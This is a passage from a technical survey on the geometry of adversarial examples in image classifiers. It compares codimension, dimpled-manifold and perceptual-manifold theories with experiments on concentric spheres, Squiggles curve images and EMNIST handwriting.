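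A perturbation can be mostly normal to the surface even if the classifier responds more strongly to each tangent direction, because there are many more normal directions. Suppose the surface has 13 dimensions, which leaves 771 normal directions, and the perturbation's tangent share is 10%. If the total squared weight along the surface is set to 1, the squared weight per direction is 1/13 = 0.077 along the surface and 9/771 = 0.012 off it. The 10% tangent share is six times the 1.7% expected of random noise.

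### Why training leaves the normal weights alone

The example assumes a large w_N, which a classifier trained by gradient descent can retain from its initialization. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss on one image with respect to the weights is a multiple of that image, so each update is a sum of multiples of training images. If all the images lie on a flat surface through the origin, so does every update. Training therefore changes only w_T and leaves w_N at its initial value.

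The same holds for the first layer of a fully connected network. Take a two-layer ReLU network with the score

f(x) = Σ_j u_j max(0, w_j · x + b_j).

For one training image, the gradient with respect to w_j is a multiple of x if unit j is active and zero otherwise, so training leaves the normal part of each w_j at its random starting value. The gradient with respect to the image is the sum of u_j w_j over the active units. Its normal part is therefore a weighted sum of those random values, which don't affect the network's output on any training image.

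Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that when the data lie in a linear subspace, small perturbations perpendicular to it can change a trained two-layer ReLU network's classification. Training doesn't change the components of the initial weights perpendicular to the subspace, so the network keeps large gradients in those directions.

Weight decay shrinks the weights that the data do not affect, but often very slowly. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST network for 40 passes in batches of 200, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Each of the 12,000 steps multiplies such a weight by 1 − 0.000001, so it ends at 98.8% of its starting value. By contrast, a support vector machine's weight vector is a combination of training images, so it has no component in a direction where every image is zero. Consistent with this, Tanay and Griffin found no tilt along the flat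 directions of the 3s and 7s.

On MNIST, the argument strictly applies only to directions like these, which involve pixels near the edge that are always black. A direction normal to the manifold at one 7 may be tangent to it at another digit, or appear in the difference between two digits, and training then adjusts the weights along it. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, because they apply the same weights to many parts of an image.

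Normal weights left over from a random start also can't fully explain why stretched L-BFGS perturbations fooled networks trained on the other half of MNIST far more often than noise of the same size did. If normal weights were only such leftovers, they would be unrelated in two networks with different starts, and a perturbation that relied on them would fool only one network. The leftovers may contribute to r, but something both networks learned must contribute too.

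### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasize the number of normal directions. They model each class as a manifold and call a classifier robust at distance ε if it correctly classifies every point within ε of a class manifold. These points form a tube around the data. The tube has the full dimension of pixel space even when the manifold has a lower dimension, so a classifier can be right on the whole manifold and wrong in much of the tube.

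Their theorem compares the tube with the balls of radius ε around the training images, which is where adversarial training checks the classifier. For n training images on a manifold of dimension k in a D-dimensional space, the fraction of the tube's volume inside the balls is at most

π^(k/2) · Γ((D − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(D/2 + 1) · n εᵏ / vol(M).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and vol(M) is the manifold's k-dimensional volume. For a fixed number of images, the bound goes to zero as the codimension D − k grows.

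This is because almost all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies near its outer surface. With 771 normal directions and a flat manifold, more than 99.9% of the volume is at least 0.99ε from the manifold. A ball of radius ε around a training image contains such a point only if the image is within 0.14ε of the manifold point nearest to it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also consider a flat sheet with training points on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the sheet. By their formula, in MNIST's 784 dimensions, the balls fill at most 0.4% of the tube around a two-dimensional sheet. For a 13-dimensional sheet, they fill at most a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

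The theorem assumes L2 distance and training images that lie exactly on a manifold of finite volume. It also requires ε to be no larger than the distance from the manifold to its medial axis, the set of points with more than one nearest point on the manifold. On MNIST this distance is at most about 1.5, half the smallest gap that Risse and colleagues measured between digits of different classes. This bound is slightly less than a typical L-BFGS perturbation and far less than the L2 length that an L-infinity limit of 0.3 allows.

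The theorem's conclusion also concerns volume, and it gives no reason to expect errors outside the balls, where a classifier may well be right. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this by comparing two learning rules. One guarantees the right label only inside balls around the training points, while the other gives every point the label of its nearest training point. For two parallel flat sheets, the first rule needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the second to be right throughout the tube, or about 90 times when k = 13. The nearest-neighbour rule needs fewer because the region closest to each training point extends far in the normal directions.

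Enlarging the digits from 784 to 40,000 pixels tests the effect of codimension on its own. The change raised codimension about fiftyfold, but the linear classifier remained about as robust per pixel as before. An attacker can perturb an image in many more directions when codimension is high, but these directions matter only if the classifier has weights in them.

### Codimension and the MNIST experiments

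Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used an iterative gradient-sign attack to compare a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The nearest-neighbour classifier resisted the attack much better than the ordinary network. It matched the adversarially trained network up to ε = 0.3, the limit used in that network's training. At ε = 0.5 it labelled 78% of the altered digits correctly, while the adversarially trained network labelled none correctly.

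This comparison favours nearest neighbours, because the altered digits were made using the networks' gradients and then transferred to the nearest-neighbour classifier. Another attack, designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier, moved a digit away from its neighbours in the right class and towards neighbours in other classes. It fooled that classifier but not the adversarially trained network. However, the altered digits started to look like the target class. Most people would call one of them an 8, but the network labelled it 0 with a confidence of 0.91. This is better described as a failure to notice a real change of digit than as robustness.

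A third attack on the adversarially trained network used no gradients. From each test digit, it stepped towards each of the other test digits, with the step cut down to the limit of 0.3, and checked the network's label. This reduced the network's accuracy to 90.6%, close to its 88.79% accuracy under the strongest attack then known. For that network, steps towards real digits were nearly as effective as steps chosen by gradient.

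None of these experiments measured the direction of the perturbation r relative to the manifold. The codimension theory predicts that r is mostly normal to the manifold, because most directions are. Perturbations that stayed mostly tangent at high codimension would contradict the theory, as would networks that did not become less robust as codimension rose with everything else fixed. Testing either prediction requires data with a known manifold.

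### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues go further than either theory above, claiming that a network's boundary runs alongside the data manifold almost everywhere. They describe training in two phases. The untrained boundary lies at a random angle, and misclassified training images pull it towards them, while correctly classified images have almost no effect. The boundary therefore moves until it lies close to the manifold. In the slower second phase, it develops shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

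A shallow dimple can give an image the same margin as a deeper one if the network's score changes more steeply in the normal direction. A margin of 2 requires a depth of 0.67 when the slope is 3, but only 0.2 when the slope is 10. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop steep normal slopes because a boundary with shallow dimples bends gently and is easier to learn.

On this account, an adversarial example is an image moved across the decision boundary at its dimple. The distance is small because the dimple is shallow, and the perturbation looks like noise because a direction normal to the image manifold contains nothing that resembles the other class. The model also predicts that adversarial training can reduce accuracy, because deeper dimples force the boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, and it may misclassify some of them. Deeper dimples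 should also give the gradient a larger component tangent to the manifold, so the perturbations should begin to resemble the target class.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases on lines and planes, where the boundary is visible. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. The distance was already small before training. As the model predicts, it fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. But a falling distance doesn't show that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold, since a boundary that crossed the manifold more often would also be closer on average.

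The direction of r is a more specific test. If normal slopes are unusually steep, the ratio of r's length to the length of its tangent part should be higher than it is for random noise. Using an estimated manifold, Shamir and colleagues found that the average ratio was higher than for noise on CIFAR-10 (5.59 against 4.89), but lower on ImageNet (5.5 against 6.48) and MNIST (3.68 against 7).

The MNIST result means that about 7% of the perturbation's squared length lay in the 16 estimated tangent directions and 93% in the 768 normal directions. The average tangent direction therefore had almost four times the share of the average normal direction. As in the worked example, r was mostly normal because there were so many normal directions, not because the network was especially sensitive to them. This fits the codimension theory and contradicts the dimpled manifold model's claim of unusually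 steep normal slopes. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be an exception because a linear classifier can separate the digits fairly well.

### Difficulties for the dimpled manifold model

Paiton and colleagues estimated how strongly the decision boundary bends on CIFAR-10, both at points between images of different classes and at points near adversarial examples. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, although deeper dimples should make it bend more. This is evidence against the prediction that adversarial training deepens the dimples, but it isn't decisive, because the sharp turns could occur along a few tangent directions, or at the rims of the dimples, where an attack that looks for the nearest boundary point would seldom end.

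The explanation of why the decision boundary clings to the data also depends on where the data lie. In Shamir and colleagues' experiments on lines and planes, the data lay at a height of 0.5, so each training image had a nonzero coordinate in the normal direction and training could change the first-layer weights along it. At a height of zero, the gradient would not change those weights, and because the experiments kept the output weights fixed, a steep slope in the normal direction could come only from the random initialization. Repeating the experiment at different heights would show how much of the clinging is due to the position of the data.

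Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main open problem, and hope that the shape of the manifold, which different networks share, will help to explain it. The shape alone isn't enough, because transfer also requires the networks' boundaries to pass on the same side of an image more often than they would by chance. Two boundaries can closely follow the same surface while one passes above a given 7 and the other passes below it. A perturbation that pushes the 7 across one boundary then moves it deeper into the correct class for the other network.

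A more general objection to the dimpled manifold model is that some adversarial examples seem to lie on the manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) cite such findings as proof that no theory based only on leaving the manifold can be complete. This limits how much the model explains, but it could still be right about the closest adversarial examples, which may be off the manifold.

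### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. In most of their experiments, "confidently" means with a probability above 0.9. They argue that this set has far more dimensions than the set of images that people would assign to the class. Volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, so the network's set fills much of pixel space and passes close to every image. Unlike the codimension theory, which depends on the dimension of the data, this theory depends on the dimension of the network's set.

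They illustrate the idea with a filled ellipsoid of dimension d placed at random in a D-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the part of the distance that the ellipsoid can't cover because it has no extent in D − d directions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

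This reproduces the trend but not the size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74.

To study real networks, Salvatore and colleagues started from images of uniform random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned high confidence to a chosen class. They measured the dimension of these samples mainly with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the samples' principal components. The ratio equals D, the number of input dimensions, if the variance is equal in every direction, and 1 if only one direction varies. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for samples generated with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for photographs of a single class.

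Across 18 networks of varying robustness, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and random noise was farther from these sets. The most robust networks' sets still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with between 80 and 140 dimensions, the noise turned into a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

The meaning of "dimension" is unclear here. However robust a network is, its set has all 3,072 dimensions, because its probabilities are continuous and the set therefore includes a small region around each of its images. The human set does too, since people still recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph. The participation ratio instead measures how widely a particular collection of samples is spread, and the samples compared here are altered noise for the network and real photographs for people.

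The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation with distance. The samples start as uniform noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio is almost the same. The ratio can fall substantially only if the samples move a long way. Robust networks usually assign correct images a probability of 60% to 70%, so their samples have to move farther than is typical for these networks to reach the threshold of 0.9.

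The correlation with robustness is more informative because it links a network's behaviour around photographs to its behaviour around noise. The correlation is loose, though, since one network with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which is nearly as high as for a network with no robustness.

The theory barely constrains the direction of r. A class that fills most of pixel space should be close in a great many directions, most of them normal to the data. Salvatore and colleagues accept off-manifold adversarial examples as a consequence but don't limit the theory to them, so measuring r_T and r_N would hardly test it. A highly robust network whose classes all had noise-like dimension would contradict the theory, as would a network with low-dimensional classes and no robustness. Salvatore and colleagues didn't test MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks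 from a black image had similarly produced images that a network classified as digits and no person could read.

### Vulnerable points and the attacks that reach them

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates the question of which points on the manifold are vulnerable from the question of how an attack gets from them to an error, which other theories tend to treat together. Each point x on the manifold has an escape energy φ(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that takes x to the decision boundary along a permitted path. The points with φ(x) ≤ δ form the escape set for a budget δ, and the share of the data in this set is the share vulnerable at that budget.

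An image's escape energy depends on whether paths can run anywhere in pixel space or are restricted. In the example with tangent and normal weights, the same image has an escape energy of 0.63 if paths may leave the surface and 2 if they must stay on it. At a budget of 1, it belongs to the escape set only if paths may leave the surface. People who disagree about whether adversarial examples are on or off the manifold may therefore partly be disagreeing about which paths to allow.

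Escape energy is also based on the best possible path. A gradient attack may not find that path, so an image can be vulnerable even when the attack fails on it.

Huang makes no general prediction about the direction of the perturbation r, because it depends on the classifier and the permitted paths, so measuring that direction can't refute the framework. However, the framework assumes a smooth manifold with one fixed dimension. This may not hold for a given dataset, and the dimension estimates for separate MNIST digits make it doubtful for MNIST.

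## Experiments on synthetic data whose manifold is known

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of handwritten digits lies, so nobody can be certain that an attack stays on it. Some researchers have therefore generated data from a formula. If the data are all the points at distance 1 from the origin, a point at distance 1.02 is off the manifold by exactly 0.02. If a program draws images from latent coordinates, every image it draws is on the manifold, so an attacker who changes only the coordinates never leaves it. The formula also determines the true labels, and researchers can generate as many training examples as time allows.

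Two studies on synthetic data with a known manifold looked for errors that an attack can reach without leaving the manifold. One found such errors close to almost every point, while the other found few.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell two concentric spheres apart. The inner sphere has a radius of 1 and the outer one 1.3, and the data cover both evenly. Most of the experiments used a 500-dimensional space, where each sphere has 499 dimensions and a codimension of 1, so its one normal direction is radial.

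The attack is PGD with a different projection. After each gradient step, it rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere. The true label depends only on the length, so it can't change. The attack takes up to 1,000 steps and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the point.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million different points, classified 20 million random test points without error. Yet the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, and the outer sphere is 0.3 away. The perturbation is 18% of the point's length, similar to the 11% and 20% that DeepFool needed on MNIST. Adversarial examples therefore don't have to leave the data manifold, at least on data like these.

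### How errors can be both rare and close

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its decision rule comes down to a weighted sum of squares. It labels a point as inner if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the coefficients αᵢ. On the outer sphere it is 1.69 times such an average. The network is right everywhere only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69 = 0.59 and 1.

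With unlimited training data, the network learned such a solution. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. (The paper gives the number as 325 of the 500 in one place and 394 in another.)

Suppose that 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so that all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group, so its sum is close to 0.8 and the network labels it correctly. To be misclassified, the point would need five-sixths of its squared length in the first group, which has a probability far below one in a billion. But an attacker can deliberately shift squared length into the first group, and a step of 0.36 is enough to cause an error.

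Further training can even introduce such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network from a perfect solution, they could find adversarial examples after 1,000 steps, although the average loss was still falling. Higher confidence on typical points lowers the loss, and a bad coefficient almost never causes errors on those points.

### The theorem about error rates

The same paper proves that any classifier with a small but fixed share of errors on the inner sphere has errors close to most points on it. If the classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

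Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the dimension of the space and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

To prove this, Gilmer and colleagues look for the arrangement of errors that would keep them farthest from a typical point. An isoperimetric inequality, a known geometric result, shows that this is a single round cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimensions, even this cap is close to nearly every point on the sphere. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n = 500, so almost the whole sphere lies near the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. A cap that covers one-millionth of the sphere begins at 0.21. Doubling the distance therefore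 requires reducing the error rate by a factor of about ten thousand.

They compared this bound with 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the bound. A network with eight layers and 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as the simple quadratic one.

The theorem holds for any classifier that makes errors, but it relies on the strong assumption that the data cover a whole sphere evenly. It also uses L2 distance and counts only errors on the sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a nearly perfect, robust classifier of the two spheres needs only a modest amount of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one, so the distances between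 data points reveal which sphere they are on. If this is right, the errors are partly due to ordinary network training.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, also attribute the failure to a mismatch between network and data. They studied a related test that moves each training point straight across to the other sphere, which changes its true label. In earlier experiments, a network had still predicted the old label every time. A ReLU network without bias terms must do this, because multiplying its input by 1.3 multiplies its score by 1.3 and leaves the sign unchanged. Adding a large enough bias to the output removed the effect. Their result concerns steps between the spheres rather than along them, but it suggests that networks that rely mainly on the input's direction are poorly suited to classifying two spheres.

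### Whether the theorem carries over to images

Gilmer and colleagues found no comparable limit on MNIST. They looked for a hyperplane in pixel space with 1% of the digits beyond it and the rest as far from it as possible. The average distance from a digit to the region beyond the best hyperplane was 6.59, while an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% test error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So a network could in principle be much more robust without being more accurate. A distance of 6.59 isn't a realistic target for every digit, since some digits of different classes are only 3.03 apart.

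Unlike a sphere, which extends equally far in every direction, MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, so errors at the far end of a high-variance direction can be far from most digits. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that uneven data improve robustness even on a sphere in 100 dimensions, where a flat boundary is quite robust if each class occupies only a small part of the sphere.

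Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, extended the check to several image datasets. They searched for regions that contain a given share of the images and have as few other images as possible nearby. For most settings, they found that the best trained networks were much less robust than a classifier whose errors all fell in such a region would be. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports this gap for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

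Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) widened the gap with a better search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, they raised the estimate of achievable robustness from about 82% to above 93%. They conclude that the mechanism behind the spheres theorem is not the main reason why image classifiers are vulnerable. However, the error regions found by the search are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that a network can learn to keep its errors inside them.

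### Images of curves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that no change to a point on the spheres can be judged too small to see, because the points aren't images and people can't classify them. The objection doesn't affect the geometry, since 0.18 is small compared with the distances between points and the true label is certain. But the spheres can't show whether an on-manifold error is a blatant mistake or one a person might also make.

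Kindermans and Staats therefore created Squiggles, a set of images of curves. The classifier has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed most closely, the program makes each image as follows:

1. Draw 1,200 random numbers, the latent coordinates, which set the size, frequency and phase of 300 waves.
2. Add the waves to form a curve, and compute 100 points along it.
3. Join the points with straight lines and check whether any of the lines cross. This gives the true label.
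4. Scale and centre the curve, then set the brightness of each pixel by its distance from the nearest of the 100 points.

Every step except the labeling has a usable gradient, so an attacker can backpropagate the network's loss to the latent coordinates. Each image has 60 by 60 pixels, or 3,600 dimensions, but depends only on the two coordinates of each of the 100 points. The manifold therefore has at most 200 dimensions and a codimension of at least 3,400.

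Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on 66 million images, using each image once. It classified 98.75% of test images correctly, whereas always answering "no crossing" would be right for 65%. Accuracy rose from 89.35% with about 33,000 training images to 97.95% with about 2 million.

They then attacked the network with PGD, perturbing either the latent coordinates or the pixels directly. After each latent attack, they recomputed the true label so that a curve wasn't automatically counted as an error if the attack had added or removed a crossing.

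| Training | Attack | Accuracy at 60 × 60 | Accuracy at 120 × 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Ordinary | Latent, most damaging of nine budgets | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, L2 norm 0.15 | 12.86% | not given |
| With pixel noise | Pixels, L2 norm 0.15 | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| With pixel noise | Pixels, L2 norm 0.30 | not given | 88.52% |

At 60 by 60 pixels, the pixel attack changes each pixel by less than one of 255 grey levels on average (RMS), which is very hard to see. It raises the error rate from 1.25% to 87%. The latent attack raises it to only 5.2%, about four times the rate without an attack. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore exist here too, but they are much less common.

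### Comparing latent and pixel budgets

The latent budget limits changes to wave settings and the pixel budget limits changes to brightness, so the most damaging latent budget, 0.075, can't be compared directly with the pixel budget of 0.15. The comparison of the two attacks relies instead on tests of nine latent budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8, none of which pushed accuracy below 94.8%.

This defence is weaker than it looks. Accuracy fell as the attack budget rose to 0.075, then recovered at larger budgets. But an attacker with a larger budget can make every change that a smaller budget allows, so worst-case accuracy can't rise. With no limit, the attacker could turn any curve into one of the 1.25% that the network gets wrong.

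The recovery must therefore come from the attack. PGD changes the image to move the network's answer away from the original label. A large change often alters the true label too, which makes the network's new answer correct. Kindermans and Staats also observe that large changes can make a curve easier to classify. An attack that searched for disagreement between the network and the recomputed label would probably find more errors, so 94.8% is an upper bound on accuracy under the best on-manifold attack within that range. Measuring how far each latent attack moves the image in pixel space would put both attacks in the same units.

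Even so, the gap between 94.8% and 12.86% is large. Unless PGD missed most of the on-manifold errors within small latent distances, the network's weakness to tiny pixel changes comes mainly from directions off the manifold.

### Thickening the manifold with noise

If adversarial examples succeed by leaving the manifold, adding the surrounding images to the training data should make the attack fail. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Since the error rate fell from 87% to 7%, they say leaving the manifold could explain 92% of the successful attacks.

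The noise has a typical L2 norm of 0.08 × √3600 = 4.8, and they argue that an image 0.15 from the original therefore lies well inside the thickened manifold. This is true in the sense that the density of Gaussian noise is highest at the original image and is still 17% of that peak at a distance of 0.15. But in 3,600 dimensions there is so little volume near the centre that almost all noisy images are between 4.6 and 5.0 from their originals. The chance that any of 66 million noisy images fell within 0.15 of its original is effectively zero, so the network was never trained on an example from the region where the attack takes place.

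It must have generalised from the noisy images to the region inside them, and a nearly flat boundary explains how. According to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, if a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, the nearest error is at a distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.08, this distance is 0.15 when μ is 3%. A classifier with a flat boundary therefore resists the attack on an image once it gets more than 97% of the noisy copies right. The same paper found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come close to this formula.

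The effect on the weights is easiest to see in a linear classifier with squared loss, where the noise adds σ²‖w‖² to the average loss. This penalises the weights normal to the manifold, which training on clean data does not change. At least 94% of the directions in Squiggles are normal to the manifold, so most of the noise is too. But the penalty also applies to tangent weights, and noise training could improve robustness even if the attack were unrelated to the manifold. The rise to 92.84% is therefore weaker evidence for the off-manifold explanation than the failure of the latent attack.

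The 92% figure also doesn't separate off-manifold errors from on-manifold ones. Kindermans and Staats split the attack on the noise-trained network into its two components. Most of its power still came from the component that left the original manifold of curves, even though the perturbation now concentrated on a meaningful part of the drawing.

Noise training also needs a lot of data. It was much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a noise level of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

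### Which images stay vulnerable

Because a program can recompute the label, Kindermans and Staats could estimate how far a curve is from the true boundary, where it gains or loses a crossing. They used a second network, trained on a different kind of curve, to help move each image through latent space. They tried nine step sizes and recorded the smallest that changed the true label, which gives an upper bound on the distance. Using a second network made the estimate less likely to share the errors of the network they were studying.

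About 6% of all images were within the smallest step of the true boundary, compared with 53% of ordinary errors, the images that the network misclassified without an attack. Errors from the latent attack were closer to the boundary than typical images but farther from it than ordinary errors. The pixel attack on the ordinary network succeeded almost everywhere, including on curves with an obvious crossing. After noise training, the images that remained vulnerable were about as close to the boundary as ordinary errors.

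Kindermans and Staats call the remaining errors excusable, because a person might also miss a crossing in such images. Any accurate network should show this pattern, since its boundary must run close to the true one and a small push can carry nearby images across. Still, the errors left after noise training are mostly of a different kind from the blatant ones before it, although a few mislabelled images remained relatively far from the true boundary.

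### Larger images of the same curves

Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels gives 14,400 dimensions, but the curves still depend on the same 100 points. The manifold's dimension is therefore still at most 200, and the codimension rises to at least 14,200. Accuracy under the latent attack rose to 98.62%, perhaps because crossings are easier to see in a larger image. The ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

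With noise training, the classifier was less robust per pixel on the larger images. These have four times as many pixels, so an L2 norm of 0.30 changes each pixel as much as a norm of 0.15 does in the smaller images. At those norms, accuracy was 88.52% on the larger images and 92.84% on the smaller ones. When the norm was 0.15 for both, accuracy was higher on the larger images, at 96.50%. The per-pixel difference is in the direction that the codimension theory predicts. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits, however, a linear classifier remained about as robust per pixel, so the effect may depend on the type of classifier.

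### Why the two studies disagree

| | Spheres | Squiggles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions of the space | 500 | 3,600 |
| Dimensions of the manifold | 499 | At most 200 |
| Codimension | 1 | At least 3,400 |
| Training examples | 50 million | 66 million |
| Do the classes touch? | No, they are 0.3 apart | Yes |
| Errors without an attack | None in 20 million | 1.25% |

Dimension probably explains much of the difference. An attack on the spheres can move in 499 directions along the manifold but only one off it, so the experiment hardly tests whether networks are weak in normal directions. Squiggles has at least 17 normal directions for every tangent one. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their training in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors on the spheres. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was still about 0.7.

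The two training sets are similar in size, but a manifold with more dimensions needs far more data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, measured this on two classes of points drawn at random from separate high-dimensional cubes. They searched for errors inside the cubes with a method that doesn't use gradients. Below a critical training set size, they found an error near almost every correctly classified point, although test accuracy was above 99%. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the critical size almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points weren't enough.

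Madan and colleagues also trained networks on half a million computer-drawn images of objects, then searched for errors by changing only the camera or the lighting. For one network, they found an error near 71% of the images it had classified correctly, changing the camera settings by an average of 1.83%. That network's test accuracy was only 75%, so errors were common even without a search, which weakens this result as evidence against Squiggles. Of the seven networks they tested, the most accurate (82%) was vulnerable on 45% of images and the three least accurate (58% to 64%) on about 85%. On-manifold errors seem to become less common as a network learns the task better, which agrees with Squiggles.

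Whether the classes touch affects where errors fall. A series of tiny changes can add a crossing to a curve, so the true boundary runs through the manifold, and most on-manifold errors lie near it. No path along a sphere leads to the other class, so the spheres have no ambiguous region, and every error on them is blatant. Kindermans and Staats make the same criticism of the synthetic letters of Stutz and colleagues.

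MNIST resembles Squiggles in its high codimension and touching classes, but it has only 60,000 training images. The Squiggles network trained on about 33,000 images misclassified more than a tenth of the test set, so a latent attack on that network would be a closer comparison with MNIST than the attack on the network trained on 66 million images.

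## Measurements on handwritten characters, where the manifold must be estimated

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) estimated the manifold of EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in the same format as MNIST, and measured how far adversarial examples are from that manifold. They used 240,000 EMNIST images for training and 40,000 for testing.

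They concluded that ordinary adversarial examples, which an attack finds without any constraint involving the manifold, leave the manifold almost perpendicularly. They also found adversarial examples on the manifold, but these were harder to produce and became rarer as the classifier's test error fell.

### When a moved digit keeps its label

A long enough walk along the manifold turns one digit into another, so Stutz and colleagues needed a rule for when the true label has changed. Let p be the true distribution of images and labels, and let x̃ be a perturbed version of an image x with label y. Then x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example for the classifier f if

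f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Suppose 80% of the people who draw a certain shape mean a 7 and 20% mean a 1. A classifier that labels it a 1 is wrong. If an attacker lengthens the flag of a 1 until it becomes this shape, the true label changes to 7, and a classifier that outputs 7 is correct.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use the rule to dispute a claim by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on certain data. In one version of those data, the first feature equals the label, 1 or −1, with probability 0.9. The second is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 or −3, depending on the label. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6, from one mean to the other. If the first feature already differs from the label,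 the shifted example is about 600 million times more likely to belong to the other class, so under the rule it isn't adversarial.

The definition doesn't apply where images never occur, because p(y | x̃) is undefined there, so it can't give the true label of a digit off the manifold, even when the label is obvious to a person. For handwriting, p is also unknown, so Stutz and colleagues train a separate generative model for each digit and assume, for example, that everything the model for 8 produces is an 8.

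### Letters with a known manifold

To check their methods, they also made a synthetic dataset called FONTS. They rendered the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and applied 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scale and rotation to each letter in each font, producing 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the image (two for shift, two for shear, and one each for scale and rotation), so the manifold has at most six dimensions and a codimension of at least 778.

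Because the program that draws the letters has a usable gradient, Stutz and colleagues could start from an adversarial letter and search for the six numbers that give the nearest image, with the letter and font fixed. The L2 distance to that image is the distance from the manifold.

The attacks on convolutional networks used PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, up to 40 steps and five random starts, and each run stopped as soon as the label changed. The nearest image on the manifold was almost always the original letter, so the adversarial image's distance from the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation r.

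### A flat subspace through 50 neighbours

EMNIST has no such program, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each digit by a flat subspace:

1. Find the 50 images nearest to the adversarial example.
2. Subtract the original digit from each of them. The 50 differences span a subspace of at most 50 dimensions.
3. Use least squares to find the combination of these differences that is closest to r.
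4. Take the length of what is left over as the distance from the manifold.

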